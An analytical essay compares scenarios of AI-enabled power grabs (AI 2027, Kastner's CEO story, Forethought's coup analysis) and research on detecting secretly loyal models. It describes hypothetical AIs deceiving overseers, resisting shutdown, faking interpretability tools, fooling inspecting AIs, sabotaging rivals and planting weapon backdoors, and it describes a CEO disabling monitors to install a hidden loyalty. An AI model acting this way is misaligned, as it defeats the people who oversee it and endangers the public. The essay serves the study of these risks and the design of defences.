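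The main limit on AI persuasion is probably getting people to talk to the AI. According to *How do AI models persuade?*, the British AI Security Institute's account of the *Science* study, it is unclear whether people would hold such long, fact-filled conversations outside a survey. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found traditional campaigning much easier to scale up. Hedrih (2026) reported in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the paper's published version puts the cost of persuading a voter at $48 to $75 with AI, against $100 by traditional methods. At that price, persuading a million voters would cost less than the Omega Team's media company earns in a day. The team's main advantage is that people already watch its programmes, but watching is less effective than talking. In the British experiments, a conversation moved opinion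 41% to 52% more than a written message did.

Rival persuaders could also cancel each other out. The American election study also tested pro-Trump chatbots, which moved Harris voters towards him, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. If the leader's AI moves people by 13 points and the follower's by 10, and both reach everyone, the leader might gain only 3. Opponents can also attack the AI's credibility. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which a short warning that ChatGPT was biased against the reader's party cut its persuasive effect by 28%. A warning might therefore help less than a competing argument.

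Older studies suggested that AI persuasion was more limited than it now appears. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, a 2024 experiment with 25,982 Americans, found that making models bigger added little persuasive power when each person read just one message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored or interactive messages were not clearly better than a generic one. The later British experiments also found that tailoring adds little, but they found a clear benefit from conversation.

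The argument that opposing voices cancel out also assumes that they are independent. The Omega Team owns the channels on both sides of a political divide, so viewers who switch between them still see what the team wants. In *AI 2027*, the American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese counterpart secretly cooperate, and each makes the same case for an arms build-up to its own country's military.

### Why a good adviser needs little persuasion

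Kokotajlo and colleagues think their scenario would work even if Agent-5, its superintelligence, were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. They deliberately avoid assuming it could talk anyone into anything. Officials listen to Agent-5 because its advice is better and faster than anyone else's. Limits on AI persuasion therefore do little to rule out this route to political influence.

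Suppose an official receives 1,000 recommendations a year from an AI, which slants 20 of them. The other 980 are excellent, so following the AI's advice is sensible. If the official's staff check one recommendation in 20, they can expect to examine one slanted recommendation a year, and they would have to recognise that it was not an honest mistake. If they use the same AI to check, they may not find even that one.

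Officials who become suspicious of an AI adviser may still keep using it. A minister who gives up the best adviser available will be slower and less well informed than colleagues who don't, and so has a reason to wait for proof. In *AI 2027*, the critics of Agent-5 have only circumstantial evidence, and people remember earlier warnings about AI that did not come true. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that their warning about bias reduced people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it. But their participants had just started using the chatbot, while these officials would have had months of good results.

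A second AI from an independent company would be the obvious protection. To save time, the official's staff could compare the two sets of recommendations and look closely only where they differed. Such comparisons would be easier in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, where two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain, if officials could use the rivals' best models. But a second opinion becomes less useful as the leader's internal lead grows, because an official who sees the two AIs disagree will usually assume that the clearly weaker one is wrong.

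## Whom the AI systems obey

When officials rely on a biased AI adviser, whoever the adviser serves gains influence. The same lead could therefore give power to the company as an institution, a small committee, one executive or no human.

| Whom the AI obeys | Where this happens | What protects the arrangement | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, through written rules | OpenBrain's stated aim for every model | Staff and monitors who check the AI against the rules | Someone rewrites the rules, or the training fails |
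| A small committee | Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | Members watch one another | One faction removes the others, or Congress takes control |
| One executive | Kastner's story | Nobody else knows | Someone finds out, or the AI was never loyal |
| No human | Race ending of *AI 2027* | The AI designs its own successors | People switch it off early enough |

### The fork in *AI 2027*

OpenBrain sets out how its AI should behave in a document called the Spec, which combines broad aims, such as helping the user and obeying the law, with a long list of specific rules. The company trains each model to follow the Spec but can judge the result only by watching what the model does. A model that always tells the truth in tests may value honesty, or it may have learned which statements the testers can check.

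Agent-4 develops the wrong goals because most of its training rewards success at hard tasks and only a small part rewards honesty. Where researchers can't check the answers, a claim that only looks honest scores as well as an honest one. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that Agent-2 is mostly aligned and that Agent-3 has the wrong goals but doesn't plot against anyone. Agent-4 understands that its goals differ from OpenBrain's and works to protect its own. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that researchers have no consensus on what goals such systems would develop, and they offer this account as one specific hypothesis.

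In the race ending, OpenBrain applies some quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 produces a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives correct results in every test case but wrongly reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. Before releasing Agent-5 to the public, OpenBrain argues that it would always refuse malicious requests from bad actors. This is true, according to a note in Kokotajlo and colleagues, but an AI can refuse to help terrorists and still not obey its owners.

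In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's staff lock the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. They then isolate older versions and ask each the same questions about its past research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated for humans, but they contradict one another on the details, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. One of the two main changes in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* concerns this shutdown. A reader praised that scenario for exploring how Agent-4 might resist.

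OpenBrain's next model, Safer-1, has to reason in plain English. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and it still has the wrong goals because its training is much like Agent-4's. But staff can now read its plans. They try many training methods, check the goals each one produces against the Spec, and use what they learn to build Safer-2, which has the goals they intended.

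The Spec is vague about whose orders the AI follows, but seems to put the company's leaders at the top. By November 2027 the leadership includes officials and the heads of rival companies, and a few of these people fantasise about taking over the world. Kokotajlo and colleagues give several reasons why none of them tries. Some have scruples. Others fear that their allies or the AI would betray them, and don't want to deceive the alignment team that is trying to save their lives. A secret plan would also be hard to hide in an AI whose reasoning people can read.

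The Oversight Committee, which by then includes five to ten executives and five to ten officials, then adopts rules that make a later attempt harder:

- The whole committee must approve any change to the Spec.
- The AI must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future models.
- Every member can read every other member's conversations with the AI.

Because of the last rule, nobody can get secret campaign advice in the 2028 election, and the committee gives both main parties equal access. Some members act on principle, and others worry that a colleague might go to the press.

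Rodriguez and Cox describe the endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, but the slowdown ending is less definite. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect its committee eventually either to surrender control of the AI to elected institutions or to use it to end democracy, and they find both plausible. If the committee is divided, neither side can use the AI for itself alone, and the losing side can appeal to Congress. A single executive with a secretly loyal AI has no colleagues who could make such an appeal.

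### Kastner's chief executive

Kastner wrote *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* because neither ending of *AI 2027* leaves a chief executive in charge. According to the AI Futures Project's introduction to the story, even in the slowdown ending the government partly nationalises AI development before the point of no return, so the chief executive is only one of several people with a say. A note adds that a takeover by the chief executive is less likely if training an AI to have the right goals proves so hard that the government must coordinate a slowdown, because officials will then be watching the company. Kastner therefore assumes that the training works without a slowdown, but that nobody can reliably check the result.

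In July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive believes that superintelligence is imminent and that the government has not realised it. He expects officials to panic when they do. They might nationalise the company, regulate it out of existence or use its AI for their own political ends. Kastner compares the chief executive's position to that of Robert Oppenheimer, who lost his security clearance once the government no longer needed him. The chief executive wants a good future for humanity and also likes being in control, and for both reasons he does not want the government to push him aside.

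He doesn't know how to alter the models himself and doesn't dare ask an engineer for something so close to treason. But he has a private version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. AI systems already do most of the company's research, so few people would notice a change. The main obstacle is the automated monitoring, which OpenBrain set up mostly to catch spies and hackers. His private Agent-3 thinks it could make the company's models loyal to him if he arranged access and had some monitors switched off. He tells it to work out the details and wait.

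In August, as calls for government oversight grow, he gives the order. He tells himself he can decide later whether to use the loyal AI. He already has many of the permissions and gets the rest from a few submissive employees by telling them he is investigating insider threats. OpenBrain has just discovered Chinese spies, so the request seems reasonable. Copies of the assistant then retrain the company's models. When Agent-4 arrives, it appears to follow the Spec, but its real goal is to advance his interests.

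The President sets up the Oversight Committee later that year, and the chief executive loses his special access. Several other members consider seizing power, but Agent-4 deters them by exaggerating the risks. The committee therefore fails to restrain the person who most needs it, although it restrains everyone else. Agent-4 passes its loyalty on to Agent-5.

In early 2028 the remaining danger comes from rival American companies, which are three to six months behind. Agent-5 and the committee persuade the government to pool the country's computing power in one project, in the name of staying ahead of China. The rival chief executives are suspicious and demand that their own AI systems inspect Agent-5. The government agrees, but Agent-5 recognises the tests, can rearrange its own workings to fool weaker AI systems and can hack the equipment they use. The inspection finds nothing wrong, and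 the rivals, some of whom really are envious, look like conspiracy theorists.

Agent-5 then spreads through the economy, the government and the armed forces. It advises everyone with ambitions, but gives the chief executive and his allies better advice and quietly sabotages his rivals at important moments. It also runs most social media algorithms, or writes the code for them, and promotes flattering stories about him. One of his close associates wins the presidency in November and makes him a special adviser. He gradually replaces the President's other advisers with people loyal to him. Before long, Chinese diplomats settle matters with him first and then meet the President as a formality. He doesn't need to seize power by force, though he probably could, because Agent-5 has planted hidden weaknesses in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons.

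The public has no single day on which to resist. Until August 2027, one suspicious engineer might have stopped the plan. Kastner thinks the chief executive is essentially in a winning position once Agent-4 is loyal to the chief executive, although a rival with an equally capable AI could perhaps still have exposed that loyalty. That chance disappears when the rivals' computers start running Agent-5. By the time people joke about who really governs, the army also depends on Agent-5.

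### How a company could stop its own chief executive

Kastner thinks a sufficiently worried government could prevent this outcome, and more easily than it could prevent misalignment. Several of his proposals would remove something the plot depends on. If every powerful model had to follow the Spec, including models for internal use, the chief executive would not have an assistant that never refuses. If he had only the access his job required, and several people had to approve any further access, he could not switch off the monitors with help from a few compliant employees. Ideally, no single human or AI would understand the whole monitoring system, so none could plan a way around all of it.

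The company would have difficulty imposing these limits on the person who runs it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, rates foreign states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely ones. But it singles out executives for scrutiny because they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. It also warns about junior engineers, who work directly on the training and attract less attention.

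People who run AI companies have taken seriously the possibility that one of them would want to take over. Emails released in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman show that OpenAI's founders discussed the danger of an "AGI dictatorship". In one, Ilya Sutskever argued against a structure that would let the email's recipient become a dictator if he chose to. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, listed AI companies among those who might seize power in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. These examples are a reason not to treat the motive as pure fiction, though they don't show how many executives would try.

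### What counts as a secret loyalty

According to Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a specific principal, meaning the person or group it serves, while it appears to operate normally. For comparing the scenarios, this can be split into four conditions:

1. The system serves a particular person or group.
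2. When that person's interests conflict with those of the people it appears to serve, it favours that person.
3. It hides this from the people it appears to serve.
4. Someone gave it this disposition on purpose.

An AI that openly obeys the boss does not meet the third condition. For example, the President in *AI 2027* could openly claim command over military AI as commander-in-chief. But a boss can use open authority to create a secret loyalty. If the Spec tells the AI to follow the chief executive's orders, he can order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would probably not be illegal. Kastner describes a mixed case, in which the internal Spec resolves conflicts in the chief executive's favour but the public sees only a summary that omits this. Staff who read the full version would know about the loyalty and could reveal it.

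A misaligned AI usually fails the fourth condition, because nobody meant it to have its goals. The two terms can still overlap, depending on whose intentions count. In Kastner's story, Agent-4 does what the chief executive intended but not what OpenBrain, as a company, intended. Agent-5 in the race ending nearly meets the definition, since Agent-4 deliberately designed it to serve Agent-4 in secret, but it lacks a human beneficiary. Kastner notes that making the successor loyal to the chief executive is the same technical task for his Agent-4 as making it share Agent-4's own goals.

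A harder case is a model that favours its maker's commercial interests. Suppose an assistant recommends its maker's cloud service even when a competitor's is cheaper and just as good. If the company tells customers about this, the loyalty is open. If the assistant learned this because its training data happened to praise the company, the bias is unintended. If managers trained it to steer customers and to deny doing so, it meets all four conditions.

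The term "secret loyalty" covers both a dishonest sales assistant and an AI that helps someone take over a country. The two differ in how many situations the loyalty covers and how far the AI would go. Banerjee and Aarne similarly distinguish systematic political bias from sophisticated secret loyalty. Evaluators can find the bias by asking about the subject repeatedly, because it shows up every time. A sophisticated secret loyalty is much harder to find, because the AI makes plans for its beneficiary in new situations and adapts to avoid detection. A commercial bias should be about as easy to find as a political one.

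A company could still move from the first kind to the second in small steps. Banerjee and Aarne point out that news networks and social media platforms already enforce certain views through editorial policy and content moderation, and that the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is blurred. An assistant might first favour the company's products, then its position on regulation, then its preferred candidates, and managers could defend each change as ordinary business.

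### Searching for hidden goals

In a 2025 Anthropic study by Marks and colleagues, one group trained a model with a hidden objective to test whether other teams, given different levels of access to the model, could discover it. According to Lamerton and Roger, simply asking the model never revealed the objective under realistic conditions. Researchers could recover it with a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into parts people can interpret.

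Lamerton and Roger then studied loyalty to a particular person. They trained three small open models to encourage users to take extreme and harmful action that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views favoring such action. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations with such users, at most 2.5% of similar conversations with users who lacked those views, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

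The researchers audited the models only from the outside. They asked direct questions, wrote the start of an answer for the model to finish, and let it write both sides of a conversation, among other techniques. They also used an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. They made 30 attempts with each of the simpler techniques at each of several levels of knowledge:

| What the auditor knew in advance | Attempts with the simpler techniques that revealed the loyalty |
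|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also the kind of user who sets it off | 0% |
| The politician, but not the kind of user | 0–17%, depending on the model and technique |

Even 17%, or five clear cases in 30 attempts, would be enough for an auditor who could keep trying, because the simpler techniques produced no false alarms on the original, untrained models. The main difficulty is knowing whose name to try. Lamerton and Roger used 20 automated conversations to check one combination of a politician and a situation. At that rate, an auditor with 50 possible beneficiaries and 100 possible situations would need 100,000 conversations. The researchers consider an exhaustive search impractical for even a moderately broad set of possibilities.

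A chief executive would be easier to find than an unknown politician, because he would be on any sensible list of suspects. The same search over ten executives would take 20,000 conversations, which a large AI company could run. But unlike Agent-5, these small models had not learned to recognise an audit. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to scheme for someone, but may soon gain them.

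Checking the training data worked better than questioning the finished models. Lamerton and Roger had another AI read random samples of 100 conversations from the data and rate how worrying each conversation was. When one conversation in eight was planted, seven got the highest rating, and five of those were planted. When one in 32 was planted, three got the highest rating, and one of those was planted. These results would be enough to start an investigation, though the numbers are tiny. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may learn to hide a loyalty in data that looks innocent. In Kastner's story, the chief executive has the monitors switched off during the retraining, so this defence would work only if he could not switch them off.

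Lamerton and Roger did not examine their models' internals, but they recommend it as the next step. Earlier researchers had used simple probes of a model's internal activity to detect hidden triggers, but nobody knows whether such probes would work on a model trained to evade them.

### Training that doesn't carry over

Both kinds of takeover depend on how well training in one setting carries over to others. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, honesty training carries over only partly. Agent-3 passes OpenBrain's honesty tests on well-defined machine learning tasks, where researchers can easily tell honest answers from dishonest ones, but on philosophical and political questions it still tells users what they want to hear.

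Training that carries over poorly to new situations makes an AI takeover more likely. A model could behave well in every test, then act on different goals once it was running factories or advising a cabinet, because its training included nothing like that work. This could happen without anyone intending it, and the good test results would give people a reason to trust the model with more responsibility.

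A chief executive who wanted a loyal AI would face the same problem. Lamerton and Roger found that training a model to respond to a fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000 examples and then worked every time. Training a model to be loyal to a politician took about 60,000 examples and worked about 70% of the time. When the automated auditor tested the same models with its own conversations, knowing both the politician and the right kind of user, the loyal behaviour appeared in only 40–50% of them. It almost never appeared in models whose planted examples were mixed into a much larger amount of ordinary data. A version trained without counterexamples also helped other politicians in up to 19 of 100 conversations. This suggests a loyalty to a type of politician rather than to one person, so a chief executive's AI trained this way might also help his rivals.

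An AI's mistakes could also expose the person it is secretly loyal to. If it had a million conversations a day and revealed its loyalty in only one of every 100,000, someone would have ten chances a day to notice. But the loyalty only has to survive into the next model and hold on a few decisive occasions. Lamerton and Roger also think a well-funded attacker with better data could produce a more reliable loyalty than they did.

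A simple calculation relates the risk of a takeover by AI to the risk of a takeover by a person. Let p be the chance that training gives an AI the goals its trainers want, q the chance that inspectors catch a hidden goal in time, and a the chance that someone in a position to install a secret loyalty tries to. Suppose every hidden goal the inspectors miss leads to a takeover. The chance of a takeover by AI is then (1 − p)(1 − q), and the chance of a takeover by a person is p × a × (1 − q). In the table, a is 10%.

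| Training works (p) | Inspectors catch a hidden goal (q) | Takeover by AI | Takeover by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |

The pattern doesn't depend on the percentages, which are only examples. Better training makes a takeover by AI less likely and a takeover by a person more likely, because the person can rely on the AI. Better inspection makes both less likely. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* goes well at first largely because people can read the AI's reasoning, which exposes hidden goals that would serve either kind of takeover. This protection weakens within months, because humans can't follow Safer-3's reasoning and depend on Safer-2 to check it. AI systems also write most of the safety case for Safer-4.

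The value of a also depends on p, since a chief executive who doubts the training has less reason to try. Kastner points out that an AI loyal to the chief executive looks the same from outside as one that is using him and will turn on him later. Both would give him excellent advice and help him rise. His plan works only because nobody, including him, can check the AI's goals. Kastner hopes this will deter people from trying. It might not deter a man who is already convinced the government is about to take his company, especially if, like the one in the story, he discusses the plan only with a copy of Agent-3.

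## Turning the lead into military force

Kastner's chief executive never has to use force, because he rules through a President who already commands the army. Without such a President, a company seeking military power would have to take control of a state's forces, build its own, or arm a government that shared its aims. Forethought's researchers focus on how a state could be seized from within, while Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* focus more on one state overpowering another.

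### Why coups have needed people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out the case in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Even dictators need many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to carry out orders and workers have to keep the economy running.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people, with robots and drones doing the physical work.
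3. A small group, or one person, could therefore seize a state and keep it without winning over anyone else.

History supports the first premise, although a coup can have very few active participants. Forethought cites coups in which 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, 60 overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) and 10 seized power in Ghana in 1981. These coups succeeded because the rest of the army did not intervene.

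In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups succeed. Soldiers don't want to kill their colleagues, so in a crisis most of them try to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore have to make everyone believe that the coup has already succeeded. They might capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them, or call the senior officers together, declare that everyone present has agreed, and count on nobody objecting. An officer who hates the plan may keep quiet because he can't tell what the others think.

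A coup rarely works in a mature democracy, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. Plotters also need cooperation after they take power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country.

The second premise concerns technology that doesn't exist yet. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace a soldier. The robots are further off, but it estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such an AI, if each needed about as much computation as a human brain.

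But a coup wouldn't require an all-robot army. Davidson thinks it would be enough if 10% of the military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This complicates the design of safe military AI, because standing aside when the law is unclear looks like the cautious choice, yet a robot that does so is acting like the soldiers who let ten men take over Ghana.

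If both premises hold, the new ruler would also be harder to remove than earlier rulers. Strikes and civil disobedience would achieve little against a government whose workers were machines. The ruler could also replace the people who had helped with the coup, which gives potential allies a good reason to refuse to help.

### Three conditions that raise the risk

Forethought identifies three conditions under which AI would make a coup much easier: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

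Singular loyalty means that an AI workforce openly obeys the head of an institution. In one of Forethought's examples, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when they conflict, so the robots will sometimes obey an illegal order. This can happen even if nobody involved is planning a coup. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If an army removed the operators and changed nothing else, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order.

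Secretly loyal AI could give the same control to someone with no right to command the army. As in Kastner's story, each generation of AI would pass the loyalty to the next, until one designed weapons for the military. Forethought warns that even strict testing when the military buys the weapons could come too late, because the AI systems that designed them would already be working to get them through the tests.

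Exclusive access is an internal lead that only a few people can use. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone brings as much progress as three recent years. That is roughly the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. If that happened, a chief executive who kept the newest model to himself for those four months could be three years of progress ahead of his own staff and other companies.

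Each of these conditions can help bring about the others. If AI systems openly obey a chief executive, he can have secret loyalties built into AI, and if only he has access to the best AI, outsiders will find those loyalties harder to detect. A secretly loyal AI can work at full strength for him and deliberately do worse for everyone else, which widens his advantage.

In a Forethought scenario, an official named Nathan Reeves runs a centralised American AI project in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has these systems make all future ones loyal to him. The army buys drones and tanks built on the loyal systems, so Reeves controls its weapons and does not have to defeat it. When the President escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House.

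### Presidents, officers and executives

The three kinds of plotter that worry Forethought most would start with different advantages.

| Plotter | Already has | Still needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | A legal claim to the army's obedience | Military AI that obeys even illegal orders | Courts, legislators and officials who can see what is happening |
| Military officer | Command of some forces | Other forces to join in or stay out | Other officers, and AI systems the officer does not control |
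| Company executive | The best AI | Control of weapons that belong to the state, or weapons of his own | Anyone who discovers the plan |

A head of state can take control of military AI almost entirely in public. In the scenario Davidson describes on AXRP, tension with China is rising, the United States is rushing to deploy military AI, and the President says that it should of course obey the commander-in-chief. Critics warn that this would make a coup possible, but the President is politically strong enough to overrule them. He doesn't need AI that is secretly loyal to him or a brilliant strategist. Davidson thinks that robots obeying only the President would violate the intent of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that its text, written long before robot armies, would forbid them.

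An officer attempting a coup would have to influence what other soldiers believe. In Forethought's example, most of the military relies on the same AI adviser, and a few officers have access to the most advanced hacking tools. They take over the adviser and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coup plotters have long seized radio stations for the same purpose, but here each soldier has learned to trust the source. This would be much harder if different units used advisers from different companies. Filan, the interviewer, suggested that an admiral might win over the robots under his command, but Davidson thought the people who buy and set up the software would be better placed to do so.

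The company executive has the best AI from the start, but no army. Weapons manufacturers are a useful comparison because they have long made the equipment for a coup, yet Davidson knows of none that has staged one. He says this is because soldiers trained by the state have to operate the weapons, and because several manufacturers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers. If a single company's AI designed most of those weapons, manufacturers would no longer need to conspire either.

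Forethought argues that a company without an army could gain control of the state's existing forces through secret loyalties or hacking, without beating them in battle. It might need only a fraction of them, provided it could keep the others from intervening.

This answers the objection in principle, but it would be hard to do in practice. Davidson expects a modern military to use hundreds of different AI systems in many kinds of equipment. A company's general-purpose model would probably not control the drones itself, so it would have to help design the specialised systems that did and make sure they would all eventually obey the company. Contractors would review the designs, and a military already looking for Chinese interference might find the company's interference. Even if the company succeeded at first, someone who had kept a copy of the model could run a new test five years later and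 expose its loyalty to the company. Davidson thinks the task might be impossible.

A lead of a few months could also end before there were enough autonomous weapons for a takeover, because armies usually take years to introduce new equipment. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is already far ahead by August 2027, but officials are still only discussing whether to connect the newest models to military command networks. Forethought expects competition between countries to speed up the introduction of autonomous weapons, in which case a war scare would help an executive planning a coup.

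An executive planning a coup would also have to trust his AI. Filan argued that even a 5% chance that the AI had its own agenda should deter an executive who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company willing to release the model would have accepted most of that risk anyway, but he agreed that a coup would require putting the AI into the military faster and more widely. A commenter on a forum copy of *AI-Enabled Coups* thought human coups would make AI takeovers more likely, because the plotter would have to let AI systems seize power and couldn't easily use people to supervise them.

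### Building a private army

An executive could build his own weapons instead of using the state's. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) lists this as "self-built hard power". In Forethought's example, a company automates its research and then its physical work, raises trillions of dollars and builds vast numbers of factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which neutralise the country's leaders.

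Nobody has to hide a weapon until the last step, because ordinary factories are legal. Forethought considers it riskier and less plausible for a chief executive to secretly build a military force from the start. The government's main tools against a monopoly are also slow. Complex antitrust cases and new legislation often take years, and the company could use its money to delay both.

However, a company this large could not stay hidden, and a government that suspected a coup could act without waiting for an antitrust ruling. The army would also begin far ahead in weapons. Forethought's example works only if the company can convert its factories before soldiers reach them.

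### The Gulf War analogy

Aschenbrenner focuses on a lead between countries. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences. The American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 lives and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 lives and over 3,000 tanks.

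He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Billions of automated scientists and engineers might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. The leader would have superhuman hacking, robot armies, swarms of drones, and weapons nobody has thought of yet.

The analogy can be checked with simple arithmetic. If AI makes military technology advance k times as fast as usual, a lead of L years is worth about k × L years of ordinary progress. To match the coalition's advantage over Iraq, a leader would need the following speed-ups:

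| Lead in superintelligence | Speed-up for a 20-year gap | Speed-up for a 30-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80 | 120 |
| 6 months | 40 | 60 |
| 1 year | 20 | 30 |
| 2 years | 10 | 15 |
| 3 years | 7 | 10 |

A century of progress in a decade is a speed-up of 10. At that rate, leads of two and three years amount to 20 and 30 years of progress, which matches the Gulf War quite well, but a one-year lead amounts to only 10. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain leads China by three months, which would amount to two and a half years, much too little. Turning three months into 20 years would take a speed-up of 80. That might be possible in software, but it is hard to imagine in weapons, because somebody has to build, test and deliver them.

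Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be militarily decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast. He suggests that the first superintelligent systems might cripple older militaries by hacking, or threaten an enemy's leaders with a fairly small number of drones. But the Gulf War doesn't support this claim, because the coalition won with large numbers of weapons it had already deployed.

The Gulf War may also make a technological lead look more decisive than it usually is. In a paper for NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, Malkasian notes that the coalition lost about one soldier in 3,700, compared with between one in 50 and one in 20 in most earlier wars, and that most observers concluded that technology was now decisive. The United States later had an even greater technological advantage over insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, but struggled for years to control either country.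 Defeating an army in open desert is easier than governing a hostile population. Aschenbrenner's answer is that millions of robots could police a country and watch every citizen. He presents this as a danger of dictators getting superintelligence, and it closely resembles Forethought's concept of singular loyalty.

The firms that made the coalition's weapons in the Gulf War gained no power over the coalition, and for a company this may be the most important fact about the war. In Aschenbrenner's account, too, the developer's lead passes to a government project, and the state does the fighting.

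### The arms build-up in *AI 2027*

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, American defence officials are asking by August 2027 whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattacks. The White House asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres as a last resort. China believes that small gaps in AI will soon become critical gaps in military strength, and some Chinese officials want to act against Taiwan, the source of more than 80% of America's AI chips. China also makes overtures about arms control, without success.

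These fears matter even if neither country uses a superintelligent weapon. In the race ending, the fears drive the military build-up in the special economic zones. By 2029 the two countries have large stocks of advanced weapons and seem close to war. The secret bargain between their AI systems then takes the form of a peace agreement that the systems helped negotiate.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain acts through the state throughout and gains nothing in the end. Its AI gets an army because each government orders one to protect itself from the other. The scenario presents the robots as a way for the AI to work more efficiently, and the AI doesn't turn on humans until there are enough robots. A human plotter in charge of Agent-5 could have followed much the same route, as the chief executive does in Kastner's scenario.

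The scenarios therefore require very different amounts of hardware:

| Scenario | Developer's relationship with the state | Hardware it must obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, secretly loyal weapons | Supplies the state, then turns against it | None of its own, if the army has automated enough |
| Forethought, private army | Grows alone, then fights the state | Factories, general-purpose robots and small drones |
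| Aschenbrenner | Works through a government project | Billions of drones, millions of interceptors and the factories to make them |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | Works through the state, until its AI betrays everyone | Robots and weapons from both countries' economic zones |
| Kastner | Works through a friendly President | The Pentagon's autonomous weapons, held in reserve |

The large numbers in Aschenbrenner's row are more realistic than they look. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine makes eight million drones a year with an economy 1/125 the size of America's. In proportion to its economy, the United States would make a billion a year without superintelligence. This makes his scenario more plausible for a state, but it makes Forethought's private army less plausible, because a company that tried to overpower the government with mass-produced drones would face an opponent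 that could also make huge numbers of them.

### Whether defenders would keep up

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in July 2025 that the people defending themselves in *AI 2027* would also have advanced tools. He argued that if AI can transform weapons and industry within a few years, it should also transform the defences of everyone with access to an AI nearly as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo reposted Buterin's essay with his own comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

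How close rivals stay to the leader depends on how fast AI grows. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin explained that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes a larger one. The worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100, because whoever finds it first can use it to find the next one.

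Suppose a defender is three months behind an attacker. If the strength of both doubles every year, the attacker is always about 1.2 times as strong. If it doubles every month, the attacker is always eight times as strong, so a constant ratio is not necessarily safe. Now suppose growth accelerates, with each side's strength proportional to 1 divided by the number of months it has left before a breakthrough. When the attacker has a year left, it is 1.25 times as strong as the defender. When it has a month left, it is four times as strong, and when it has a week left, about 14 times.

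Buterin's objection is therefore strongest where growth is steady or the gap is short, as in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, where two rivals are a month behind OpenBrain. The defenders would still need time to install what their AI designed, but so would the attacker.

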